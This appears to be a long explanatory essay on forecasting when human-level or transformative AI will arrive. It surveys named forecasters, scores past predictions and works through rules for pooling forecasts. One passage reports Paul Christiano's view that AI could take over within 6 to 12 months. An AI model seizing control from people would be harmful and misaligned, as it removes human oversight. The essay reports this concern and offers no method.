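Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis put human-level AI five to ten years away in December 2025, around 2030 in May and two to three years away in October. Outlets disagree about some of his earlier figures. He bases his forecast partly on the progress of agents, which carry out multistep tasks with little supervision, but in April he had listed continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved problems. He also sets a demanding standard. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) describes his proposed test, in which a system trained only on knowledge from before 1911 would have to work out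 general relativity on its own.

Legg had long put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50%. His usual threshold for AGI, a system that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people typically can, is lower than Hassabis's. He has since raised his estimate to 65%, which Inc. Russia links to a run of scientific results, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Claude in November. The increase raises the odds from 1 to about 1.9, so Legg treated these results as less than twice as likely if AGI is coming by 2028 as if it isn't, which is a modest update for such a famous proof.

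AI's progress in mathematics changed Patel's mind much more. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November, he expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years, and thinks AI development could speed up as suddenly as mathematics did. That comparison is the weak point of his argument, because a computer can check a proof at once, while testing a new training method may take weeks of expensive experiments.

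Christiano's forecast is the most alarming. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano thinks progress is about to become very rapid and that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and presents this as a response to METR's findings at Anthropic. The forecast isn't a median. Christiano wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better, and a modest chance of takeover may be enough to justify that, so we can't infer from his statement which date he considers most likely.

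Erdil gave his median in a debate that Patel published in late November. He also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The two figures are compatible because he can take a sudden acceleration seriously and still think it probably won't happen. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Erdil argued that AI still could not do many things that people find easy, and that automated researchers would remain short of computing power and data. He and Patel disagree mainly about whether AI research itself is about to accelerate, as Patel thinks it is.

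### Inside knowledge, incentives and selection

Hassabis and Legg can see unreleased models. That access can matter a lot, since METR's staff had not expected the acceleration that their investigation found inside Anthropic. But company leaders also raise money on the promise of AGI, which may bias their forecasts towards early dates. Todd suggests a rough correction based on the past 18 months, when things that leaders expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Stretching Hassabis's two to three years in the same way widens his forecast to between late 2028 and late 2035, though a rule based on six-month predictions may not work for longer ones.

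Forecasters can have incentives other than money. Hassabis has acknowledged that he uses urgent language partly to make governments and the public take AI seriously. Incentives can also favour later dates, since a company that wants to avoid regulation may prefer to play down its progress. Erdil's date is the latest of the five, even though he co-founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate work, and so has a commercial reason to sound optimistic.

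Selection bias is harder to correct for. Suppose 20% of researchers expect AGI by 2030, and they are five times as likely as the others to publish a date. Their forecasts will then make up 56% of those published. Nobody knows the real ratio, but people who think AGI is near have more reason to talk about it, and journalists have more reason to quote them.

The same problem affects records of how people change their forecasts. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks people who have published at least two precise forecasts, including Cotra, Hassabis and Erdil. Most moved their forecasts earlier between 2023 and 2025, several moved them later during 2025, and everyone who published an update between January and April 2026 moved theirs earlier. But people who haven't changed their minds are less likely to publish an update, and the author chose forecasters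 whose records seemed best.

FutureSearch also points out that forecasters should not be able to predict which way they will revise their own forecasts. Someone who gives AGI by 2030 a 50% chance, and thinks next month's figure is equally likely to be 50% or 70%, should already be saying 60%. The author admitted in April to having a good idea which way the next revision would go. If other forecasters also expected to move their dates earlier, their published dates were already too late by their own standards.

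### AI systems as forecasters

AI forecasters may avoid some of these human incentives. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, with others finishing second and fifth. In July, a Forecasting Research Institute analysis found that AI had matched superforecasters on a regularly updated set of questions. Metaculus' professional forecasters were still ahead of individual bots in May, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, but on ordinary questions AI now matches the best people at a fraction of the cost.

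When AGI will arrive is a very different kind of question from those in the cup, which covered events over about four months, such as the price of oil and the spread of a virus. For questions like those, forecasters can learn from thousands of similar ones that have already resolved, and developers can improve a bot by giving it old data and scoring its answers. Neither is possible for the arrival of AGI.

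Leading human and AI forecasters have struggled to predict AI progress even over short periods. Astral Codex Ten reports that in summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. The Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was solved in November.

One such miss proves little, since about one in twenty events with a 5% forecast should happen. Astral Codex Ten offers two explanations for the longer run of underestimates. AI abilities tend to improve together, so many wrong forecasts may amount to one piece of bad luck. Alternatively, the usual method of starting from a base rate and adjusting it slightly may work badly for AI, where simple theories such as scaling laws have done better. The second explanation would be a serious problem for AGI forecasts, because a bot that excels at ordinary questions may have learned forecasting habits that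 work badly for AI.

Prompting a bot with a different view doesn't fix this. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute said that a bot told to assume fast timelines raises all its AI-related estimates without working out what fast progress would imply. Bots also use the same news and forecasts as people, so a bot that agrees with Metaculus may only be repeating it.

A better test would be to train an AI only on old text and ask it to forecast the following decades. Researchers could check these long-range forecasts immediately. But there is much less old text to train on, so the result might understate what current systems can do.

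## How past forecasts have turned out

Since the 1950s, people have published predictions of when human-level AI will arrive, and some are now old enough to check. Forecasts that give probabilities are much newer. Most of those that anyone has scored were made in 2022 or later and cover only a few years.

### Is AI always twenty years away?

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for AI with abilities comparable to a person's. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. This involved some guesswork, since a phrase like "within thirty years" could mean a range or a deadline.

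Of the 62 predictions by experts, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years in the future, as did 13 of the 33 by non-experts (39%). Armstrong and Sotala call this weak evidence for the common joke that AI is always 15 to 25 years away, which is soon enough to make the work sound important but late enough that forecasters will retire before they can be proved wrong. There was less support for the "Maes-Garreau law", which holds that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

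Armstrong and Sotala were more troubled by how similar the groups' forecasts were. The range of predicted waits was much the same for experts, non-experts and the 15 forecasts that had already failed. But the comparison with failed forecasts is weaker than it seems, because only forecasts with fairly short waits could have failed already. A forecast from 1970, for example, could fail by 2012 only if its predicted wait was less than 42 years.

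Armstrong and Sotala's better argument is that expert dates were often 50 years apart, so many experts must be badly wrong whatever the truth turns out to be. They expected this from research on expertise, which shows that people get good at judgements they make repeatedly and get quick feedback on. Someone who forecasts AGI gets no feedback. They also thought steady work, such as making chips cheaper, was much easier to forecast than new ideas. They gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that needed a new idea and whose solution nobody could date.

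AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a version of the collection with duplicates and survey summaries removed, which left 65 of the 95 dates. Forecasters before and after 2000 predicted similar waits, but most of the predictions were made within 20 years of one another, which left little time for the waits to change. The six predictions from before 1980 were unusually optimistic. All gave waits below the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. AI Impacts also found that people who volunteered a date in public gave dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people did in surveys, which is some direct evidence of selection bias among public forecasters.

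The joke has not held up especially well, because the expected wait for HLMI in AI Impacts' own surveys has more than halved since 2016. However, the wait is now 18 years, which is back within the joke's range.

### The 2022 tournament

The participants in the 2022 tournament on existential risk gave probabilities, so their forecasts can be scored properly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers report on the 38 of 172 questions that have known answers. Here are the probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened in AI:

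| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both expected slower AI progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. This may not be simply because experts know more about AI, since they also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did on two climate questions, and there they were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured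 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

The experts expected faster progress in both AI and climate technology than the superforecasters did. Their forecasts were more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology, so some of their advantage on AI may reflect a general optimism about technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

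Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, but assuming no change would have produced very poor forecasts of the AI benchmarks.

An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found a similar split within AI forecasts from a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

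### A survey about 2025

Readers of the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, did better on benchmarks. The site asked 421 people, mostly through its newsletter and social media, to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared their median answers with what happened:

| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
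| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

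The forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect partly because of luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast made before the announcement was around 30% below the eventual result, and the median made afterwards was around 10% above it.

The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure, but many would have guessed too low even with the correct one. The three companies were earning about $6.4 billion a year at the end of 2024, and many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion. It actually grew almost fivefold. Respondents were also overconfident about revenue. Only 58% of their 80% intervals contained the true figure, compared with 76% to 87% for most of the benchmarks.

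The median respondent also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from its models to "high", which it did. But respondents expected the public to become much more worried about technology than it did.

These forecasters were not typical, since half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI compared this half's forecasts for 2025 with those of the people who expected HLMI later, and found almost no difference in accuracy. On the benchmarks, the later group scored slightly higher on average (0.059 against −0.014), with individual scores ranging from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise by chance 39% of the time.

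Since 90% of the respondents expected HLMI by 2040, about four-fifths of the "later" group expected it in the 2030s. The result therefore compares short timelines with fairly short ones, and doesn't show how well someone who expects AGI in 2070 would have done.

### Almost everyone was too slow about 2026

AI progress has overtaken some of the LEAP panellists' forecasts within months. Before the spring 2026 survey closed, Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon passed the 3 hours that the median member of the public expected by the end of the year. The experts' and superforecasters' medians were less than half an hour higher, the Forecasting Research Institute reports. METR now struggles to measure the best models, so there may never be a firm figure for December.

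Todd joined LEAP in August 2025 and is one of the forecasters he scored in his October 2026 comparison. He had forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel's forecasts, and 97% in 2030. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, also well above the average, and AI reached 53% a year early. The panel's forecasts varied widely. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% on that benchmark's hard problems by 2030.

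Revenue also grew faster than forecast. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July.

Todd gives two reasons for his misses. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also misread how benchmark scores grow. The same amount of progress that doubles a score from 2% to 4% would also double a 10% score to 20%, rather than raise it to 12%.

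The largest error was in mathematics. According to Todd, the median researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, 21 months after the survey. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude followed in November.

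Other groups gave earlier dates but still expected a long wait. LEAP's experts gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. A small group of 17 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium problem* (2024) still had a median of December 2035 in June 2026, though their question also requires AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof. Todd had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict it, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

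Researchers could give a median of 2054 and still think 2026 possible, so one early surprise can't refute their whole probability curve. But mathematics was one of many cases where AI advanced sooner than expected. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, that experts did somewhat better, and that company leaders were the main group to be too optimistic, though only slightly.

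This ranking deserves some caution because Todd chose which forecasts to compare and has some stake in showing that progress beat expectations, having argued in a March 2025 article that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility. The date of his comparison also matters, because a forecast for December can prove too low as soon as AI passes it but can't prove too high until the year is over. Todd's own median for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may turn out to be too high.

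### Forecasts that came too early

The clearest overestimates concern AI's effect on jobs and the economy. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that computers would replace radiologists within five years. In an interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), he says this was "way early". He explains that cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans, so they still needed radiologists. He also says he based his idea of the job on one former student who only interpreted images, while most radiologists do much more.

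Hinton was less wrong about the technology. By his count, US regulators have approved around a hundred AI systems for interpreting scans. His mistake was inferring what would happen to radiologists from what AI could do.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made a similar mistake. Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman Admits Getting AI's Timeline Wrong* quotes a 2026 podcast in which he says he had expected GPT-4 to disrupt the software industry very soon after its release in 2023. He now thinks the industry has been "too ambitious on timelines" because people keep buying from the same companies and working in the same ways.

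Some early forecasts are hard to grade because the result depends on when they are checked. The 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which argued that AGI by 2027 was plausible, sketched AI revenue of about $100 billion a year. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* judged revenue to be well behind schedule, using spring 2026 figures of around $45 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic combined. By Todd's figures, the two companies passed $100 billion that July.

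### How fast events have moved relative to AI 2027

The *AI 2027* scenario can be checked in unusual detail because it describes what its writers expected month by month. They graded each numerical prediction themselves by dividing the actual change by the change they had predicted. For instance, the scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. That was a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, or about a fifth of the predicted pace.

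The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that overall progress was about 65% as fast as the AI 2027 scenario predicted. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion, but its valuation and the amount by which AI sped up research were behind.

The 65% depends on some debatable choices. Averaging all 15 predictions gives 75%, but seven of them were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so the group preferred to average by category to keep computing power from dominating. The choice of baseline also matters, because METR's time horizon had moved at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model but only 0.66 times the pace of the group's published curve, which contained an error.

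In the scenario, published in April 2025, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, starting 21 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the 21 months become 32, so the process starts in December 2027 and ends around May 2029. Because the group thought growth in computing power and staff would slow, it adjusted this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

By August the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The same arithmetic then puts the start between March and October 2027. Todd counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts he looked at. The scenario was meant to show the course of events its writers thought most likely, and their median forecasts were later, so they should have expected a pace somewhat below 100%.

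In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's investigation of Anthropic that AI was speeding up the company's progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise be. The scenario had placed that speedup five months later. The comparison covers only AI's effect on research, not the rest of the scenario, and it relies on a report whose key evidence Anthropic redacted. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR and is very worried herself, agrees that the debate needs far more concrete evidence.

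### What short-term accuracy says about transformative AI

There are several problems with trusting people's forecasts of when TAI will arrive because their forecasts for 2025 and 2026 were right.

A forecaster's record depends partly on the choice of questions. Forecasters can only be scored on questions with clear answers, and in AI those are mostly about benchmark results. Nobody has a good way to score forecasts of when AI will be able to manage a team or choose a research direction, though these abilities may be what holds up TAI. The mix of topics also affects who scores best. The experts would have won the 2022 tournament if it had asked only about AI, but the superforecasters might have won on climate technology alone. A hit rate can mislead for the same reason. The annual State of AI Report counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 predictions since 2018, but we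 can't tell whether that is a good record without knowing how likely each prediction seemed when it was made.

Another problem is that the scored results are not independent. The four AI results from the tournament all reflect one surprise, the rapid improvement of language models. For example, the experts gave the olympiad gold 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the ratios for all four results, which treats them as independent, gives odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI. If the four count as a single result, the odds are only the typical ratio, which is less than 3 to 1.

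Statisticians have a formula for this. If *n* results have an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

Ten benchmarks with a correlation of 0.7 between them provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent benchmarks, and a hundred provide about the same. The 0.7 is only an illustration, but Epoch AI did find that scores on the survey's benchmarks tend to rise together. All the recent scores also come from the same few years of AI development. Forecasters who happened to expect fast progress in this period therefore look skilled on every benchmark, but would have done badly on all of them if progress had stalled.

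Even strong benchmark results leave uncertainty about when TAI will arrive. Suppose a forecaster thinks fast and slow progress are equally likely, and gives AGI by 2035 a 50% chance if progress is fast and 10% if it is slow. The overall chance is 30%. Benchmark results that are three times as likely if progress is fast raise it to 40%, and results that are 65 times as likely raise it to 49%. However well AI does on benchmarks, the chance can't go above 50%, because the forecaster is also unsure whether fast progress would produce AGI by 2035.

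Epoch AI notes that Lifland and Erdil disagree less about how fast benchmark scores will rise than about what those scores mean for AGI. High scores can't settle that disagreement. They are stronger evidence against the forecasts of people who expected AGI late because they expected slow progress, as many superforecasters and LEAP experts apparently did.

Mathematics shows that a milestone can be an unreliable sign of HLMI's arrival. In AI Impacts' survey, the median date for HLMI was 2042, twelve years before the median date for solving a problem like the Riemann hypothesis. The two dates can be reconciled, since a machine could outdo every living mathematician and still fail at a problem that has defeated all of them. But such a problem was solved before HLMI arrived, so the proof did not mean that HLMI was already here.

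The gap between what AI can do and its effect on the economy is even wider. Richard Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, argues that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were clearly right, which makes the lack of disruption in jobs and growth more puzzling. Revenue is a partial exception, having grown faster than even bullish forecasters expected. But a few companies can earn $100 billion a year without changing the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

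Forecasts over longer periods would be a better test, but very few have resolved. Sarma and colleagues list this shortage among the field's main weaknesses. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, while Samotsvety gave 31% for a similar milestone. A yes would favour a forecast of 31% over one of 1% by 31 to 1, but a no would favour the 1% forecast by only about 1.4 to 1, because someone who says 31% also expects a no.

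## Mathematical rules for combining forecasts

Track records can't show whose forecast of TAI to trust, so one option is to combine several forecasts into a single curve. Most forecasters supply only two or three points, so anyone combining their forecasts has to draw a curve through each forecaster's points before merging the curves. The merging formula usually affects the result more than the exact shape of the curves does.

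### Fitting a curve to a few answers

For this step, Epoch AI used the same gamma curves as the AI Impacts surveys:

*F*(*t*) = (1/Γ(*k*)) ∫₀^(*t*/θ) *x*^(*k*−1) *e*^(−*x*) d*x*

Here *t* is the number of years after the forecast. The scale θ stretches the curve along the time axis, and the shape *k* controls how slowly it starts. If *k* = 1, a milestone that hasn't yet arrived has the same chance of arriving every year. If *k* is larger, that chance is small at first and then grows. Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%.

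A gamma curve has two adjustable parameters, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not three, though it sometimes comes close. In the 2023 survey, the median answers for HLMI were a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. A gamma curve with *k* = 1.5 and θ = 16.9 reaches those probabilities after 4.9, 20 and 53 years.

Other answers fit badly. In his 2024 analysis of that survey, Adamczewski describes a respondent who put the chance of a milestone within 150 years at 90%. The fitted curve put it at 99.98%, which multiplies the odds by 777. This happened because AI Impacts had minimised the squared difference between the stated and fitted probabilities, which treats a five-point miss near 99% as no worse than one near 50%. When the curve couldn't match all three answers, it often matched two and missed the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% point.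 More than 15% of the fits were extremely poor.

Adamczewski tried a measure that penalises errors near 0% and 100% more heavily, and then more flexible curves that pass through all three points. Neither changed the combined forecast much, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable. This result is reassuring for a survey of thousands of people, but less so for a review of ten forecasts, where one bad fit can have a tenth of the weight or more.

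### Averaging the curves or taking the median

AI Impacts combined its respondents' curves by averaging their probabilities for each year. Adamczewski considered taking the median instead. The raw answers from 2023 show how far apart the two can be:

| Probability of | Mean answer | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI within 20 years | 35% | 30% |
| HLMI within 40 years | 55% | 50% |
| FAOL within 20 years | 12% | 2% |
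| FAOL within 50 years | 25% | 10% |

For FAOL, most respondents gave very low probabilities and a minority gave high ones, which pull up the mean but hardly affect the median. Opinion is even more divided about 2080 and 2100, for which the fitted curves form one cluster near 0% and another near 100%. If, for example, 60% of respondents say 5% and the other 40% say 95%, the median is 5%, which does not reflect the view of the large minority, and the mean is 41%, which no respondent gave.

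One could average the years instead of the probabilities, but a few enormous answers then dominate the mean. The mean answer for when FAOL becomes 50% likely was about 784,000 years from now, while the median was 70 years. The median gives the same curve whether one takes it across probabilities or across years.

These are the dates at which the combined curves reach 20%, 50% and 80%:

| Milestone | Method | 20% | 50% | 80% |
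|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Grace and colleagues published 2116 for FAOL, slightly later than the 2110 here.) The last row merges the two questions and uses flexible curves as well as the median, so not all of the change comes from the median. But averaging the HLMI and FAOL curves would put the 80% point between 2110 and 2843. It falls in 2103 instead, and flexible curves make little difference, so the median must be responsible for moving it before 2110.

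The median usually gives a narrower curve than the mean, with lower probabilities for early dates and higher ones for late dates. Adamczewski chose the median mainly for convenience and had very low confidence that it was an improvement.

### Two pooling formulas

Epoch AI used two other rules, both of which let some forecasts count more than others. Suppose forecast *i* gives probability *pᵢ* and has weight *wᵢ*, and the weights add up to 1. The linear pool is the weighted average of the probabilities:

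*P* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *wₙpₙ*

The geometric mean of odds takes the weighted average of the log odds instead:

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *w*₁ ln(*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)) + … + *wₙ* ln(*pₙ* / (1 − *pₙ*))

Epoch AI used the linear pool for models. Each model starts from its own assumptions, so Epoch's staff treated the models as rival hypotheses and applied the law of total probability:

P(TAI by *t*) = Σ P(assumptions of model *i*) × P(TAI by *t* | assumptions of model *i*)

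The weight of a model stands in for the probability that its assumptions are right.

Epoch AI used the geometric mean of odds to combine people's judgements. It treated each judgement as a summary of what that person knows, rather than as a hypothesis that must be right or wrong. Other people may know different things. Taking the geometric mean of odds means averaging the log odds, which suits this view because independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, so their effects on the log odds add up.

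Treating the models as rivals under the law of total probability requires exactly one set of assumptions to be true, but several of these models could be right at once. The biological anchors model gives a 47% chance of TAI by 2050, and the brain emulation model gives 25% for a different route. If both were right and the routes were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.53 × 0.75, or 60%, whereas an equal-weighted linear pool would give 36%. Davidson's semi-informative priors aren't really a rival to either model, because they describe what someone should believe before looking at the details of AI.

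The weights add up to 1, which leaves no room for the possibility that all five models are wrong. Suppose there is a 20% chance that none of them is essentially right. The published 27% for 2050 then gets only 80% of the weight, and the overall probability could be anywhere from 22% to 42%, depending on the probability one would give for 2050 if all the models are wrong.

### Both rules on the same figures

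Using the average weights from eight Epoch AI staff members, the linear pool of the five models for 2050 is

0.50 × 47% + 0.28 × 11% + 0.03 × 8% + 0.03 × 25% + 0.16 × 8% ≈ 29%

The terms are for biological anchors, semi-informative priors, the insights model, brain emulation and phase transitions. The geometric mean of odds gives 24%, because it is more sensitive to the three low outside-view forecasts.

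For the five judgements, the average log odds are

0.08 × ln(40/60) + 0.23 × ln(63/37) + 0.40 × ln(60/40) + 0.17 × ln(60/40) + 0.12 × ln(44/56) ≈ 0.29

These terms are for the AI Impacts survey, Metaculus, Samotsvety, Cotra and Karnofsky. Log odds of 0.29 correspond to odds of about 1.34 to 1, or a probability of 57%. The linear pool also gives 57%, because all five forecasts are between 40% and 63% and the two rules nearly agree in that range.

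The same calculation for other years gives:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, linear pool | 6% | 29% | 51% |
| Models, geometric mean of odds | 6% | 24% | 51% |
| Models, published result | 8% | 27% | 54% |
| Judgements, linear pool | 24% | 57% | 85% |
| Judgements, geometric mean of odds | 24% | 57% | 88% |
| Judgements, published result | 25% | 57% | 88% |

The published results for models differ from the linear pool of the printed figures by more than rounding can explain. Even if every model's figure for 2030 had been rounded down as far as possible, the average would be only about 7%, not the published 8%. The results differ because Epoch AI pooled the fitted gamma curves, while the table printed a model's own forecast where one was available, and the fitted curve did not always pass through that forecast. The curves were evidently somewhat higher than the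 printed figures for 2030 and 2100, and somewhat lower for 2050.

The pooled curve for models is also much wider than the curve for judgements. It reaches 10% in 2032 and 90% in 3022, while the curve for judgements reaches 10% in 2025 and 90% in 2107. The models' curve is so wide because a linear pool keeps each model's long tail in proportion to its weight, and the outside-view models put most of their probability after 2100.

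### Adding up probabilities

The linear pool has a property called marginalisation, which means that adding up probabilities before pooling gives the same result as adding them up afterwards. The geometric mean of odds lacks this property.

The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example with three events, exactly one of which must happen. Each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. By symmetry, each event should get a third. The geometric mean of odds gives each one 32.5%, so the total is only 97.5%.

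The problem is larger for the five TAI models. The geometric rule gives a pooled probability of 24% for arrival by 2050 and 51% by 2100, which leaves 27% for arrival between those dates. But applying the same rule directly to the models' probabilities for that period gives 20%. The linear pool gives 22% either way.

One can rescale the results to add up to 100%, but the answer then depends on which other questions someone asked. For example, pooling the models' probabilities for three periods (up to 2050, from 2050 to 2100, and later or never) and rescaling them gives a 26% chance of TAI by 2050 instead of 24%, even though the models' forecasts for 2050 are the same.

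### Updating on new evidence

The geometric mean of odds has a different advantage, known as external Bayesianity. If all the forecasters agree on how strong a new piece of evidence is, the pooled forecast is the same whether they update on it before or after pooling.

Suppose two forecasters put the chance of TAI by some date at 10% and 50%, and then see evidence that is four times as likely if TAI arrives by then as if it doesn't. Pooling their original forecasts by the geometric mean of odds gives a probability of 25%, and multiplying the pooled odds by four raises it to 57%. If the forecasters update first, they reach 31% and 80%, which pool to the same 57%. The linear pool gives 63% if they pool first and 55% if they update first.

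The linear pool does update correctly if the weights change too. Suppose the two forecasts come from rival models, and the evidence has an 80% chance of appearing if TAI will arrive and a 20% chance if it won't. The first model then gives the evidence a 26% chance of appearing, and the second gives it 50%. After it appears, Bayes' rule moves the weights from 50% each to 34% and 66%. The new linear pool is 0.34 × 31% + 0.66 × 80%, or 63%, the same result as pooling the forecasts before updating.

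The common objection that linear pooling conflicts with Bayesian updating applies only if the weights stay fixed. When combining models, it makes sense to change the weights, because new evidence often shows that one set of assumptions is more plausible than another.

### Extreme forecasts

The geometric mean of odds is much more sensitive than the linear pool to probabilities near 0% or 100%. Adamczewski gives the example of two forecasts, 1% and 10%. Replacing the 1% with 0.1% lowers the linear pool only from 5.5% to 5.05%, but it lowers the geometric mean of odds from 3.2% to 1.0%.

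Whether that is desirable depends on why the forecast is extreme. In a comment on *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a reader imagines asking ten people about the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say 1 in 100 million and one says 1 in 10. The linear pool is about 1 in 100, which would make the tickets a very good investment, while the geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 20 million. The geometric rule is clearly better in this case, because the nine people understand lotteries and the tenth doesn't.

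But a careless or overconfident person can also give an extreme forecast. If the insights model, which has only 3% of the weight, had given 0.01% for 2050 instead of 8%, the geometric mean of odds for the five models would have fallen from 24% to 21%, while the linear pool would have stayed at 29%. A forecast of exactly 0% makes the geometric result 0%, however little weight that forecast has.

Adamczewski could not use the geometric mean of odds for the AI Impacts survey because many people answered 0% or 100%. Winsorising, which replaces extreme answers with milder ones, gets around this, but the result depends heavily on the cut-off. He found that the ordinary mean roughly matched the geometric mean of odds when every answer below 10% was raised to 10% and every answer above 90% was lowered to 90%. That cut-off is very severe, since respondents were asked for the years at which the probability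 would reach 10% and 90%.

### When to make the result more extreme

Both rules produce a result between the lowest and highest forecasts, which can be too cautious when forecasters have different evidence. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) gives an example. Someone picks one of two coins at random, a fair one or one with two heads. Two forecasters each see a flip of the chosen coin land on heads, and both correctly say there is a 2/3 chance that it has two heads. The combined probability should be 2/3 if they saw the same flip and 4/5 if they saw different flips. Their forecasts are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only the forecasts can give the right answer in both.

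Forecasters correct for this by extremising, which means moving the pooled probability *p* closer to 0% or 100%. A common formula is:

*p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ)

Extremizing multiplies the log odds by *a*. In the coin example, *a* = 2 turns 2/3 into 4/5. In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) explain why averages tend to be too close to 50%. If the true value is, say, 99%, random errors can push forecasts much lower but not much higher, so they pull the average down. This affects the linear pool more than the median or the geometric mean of odds. Sensible people also make their forecasts less extreme because they know they lack some of the evidence, although the group as a whole may have it. But in some data the best value of *a* was below 1, presumably because the original forecasts were too extreme.

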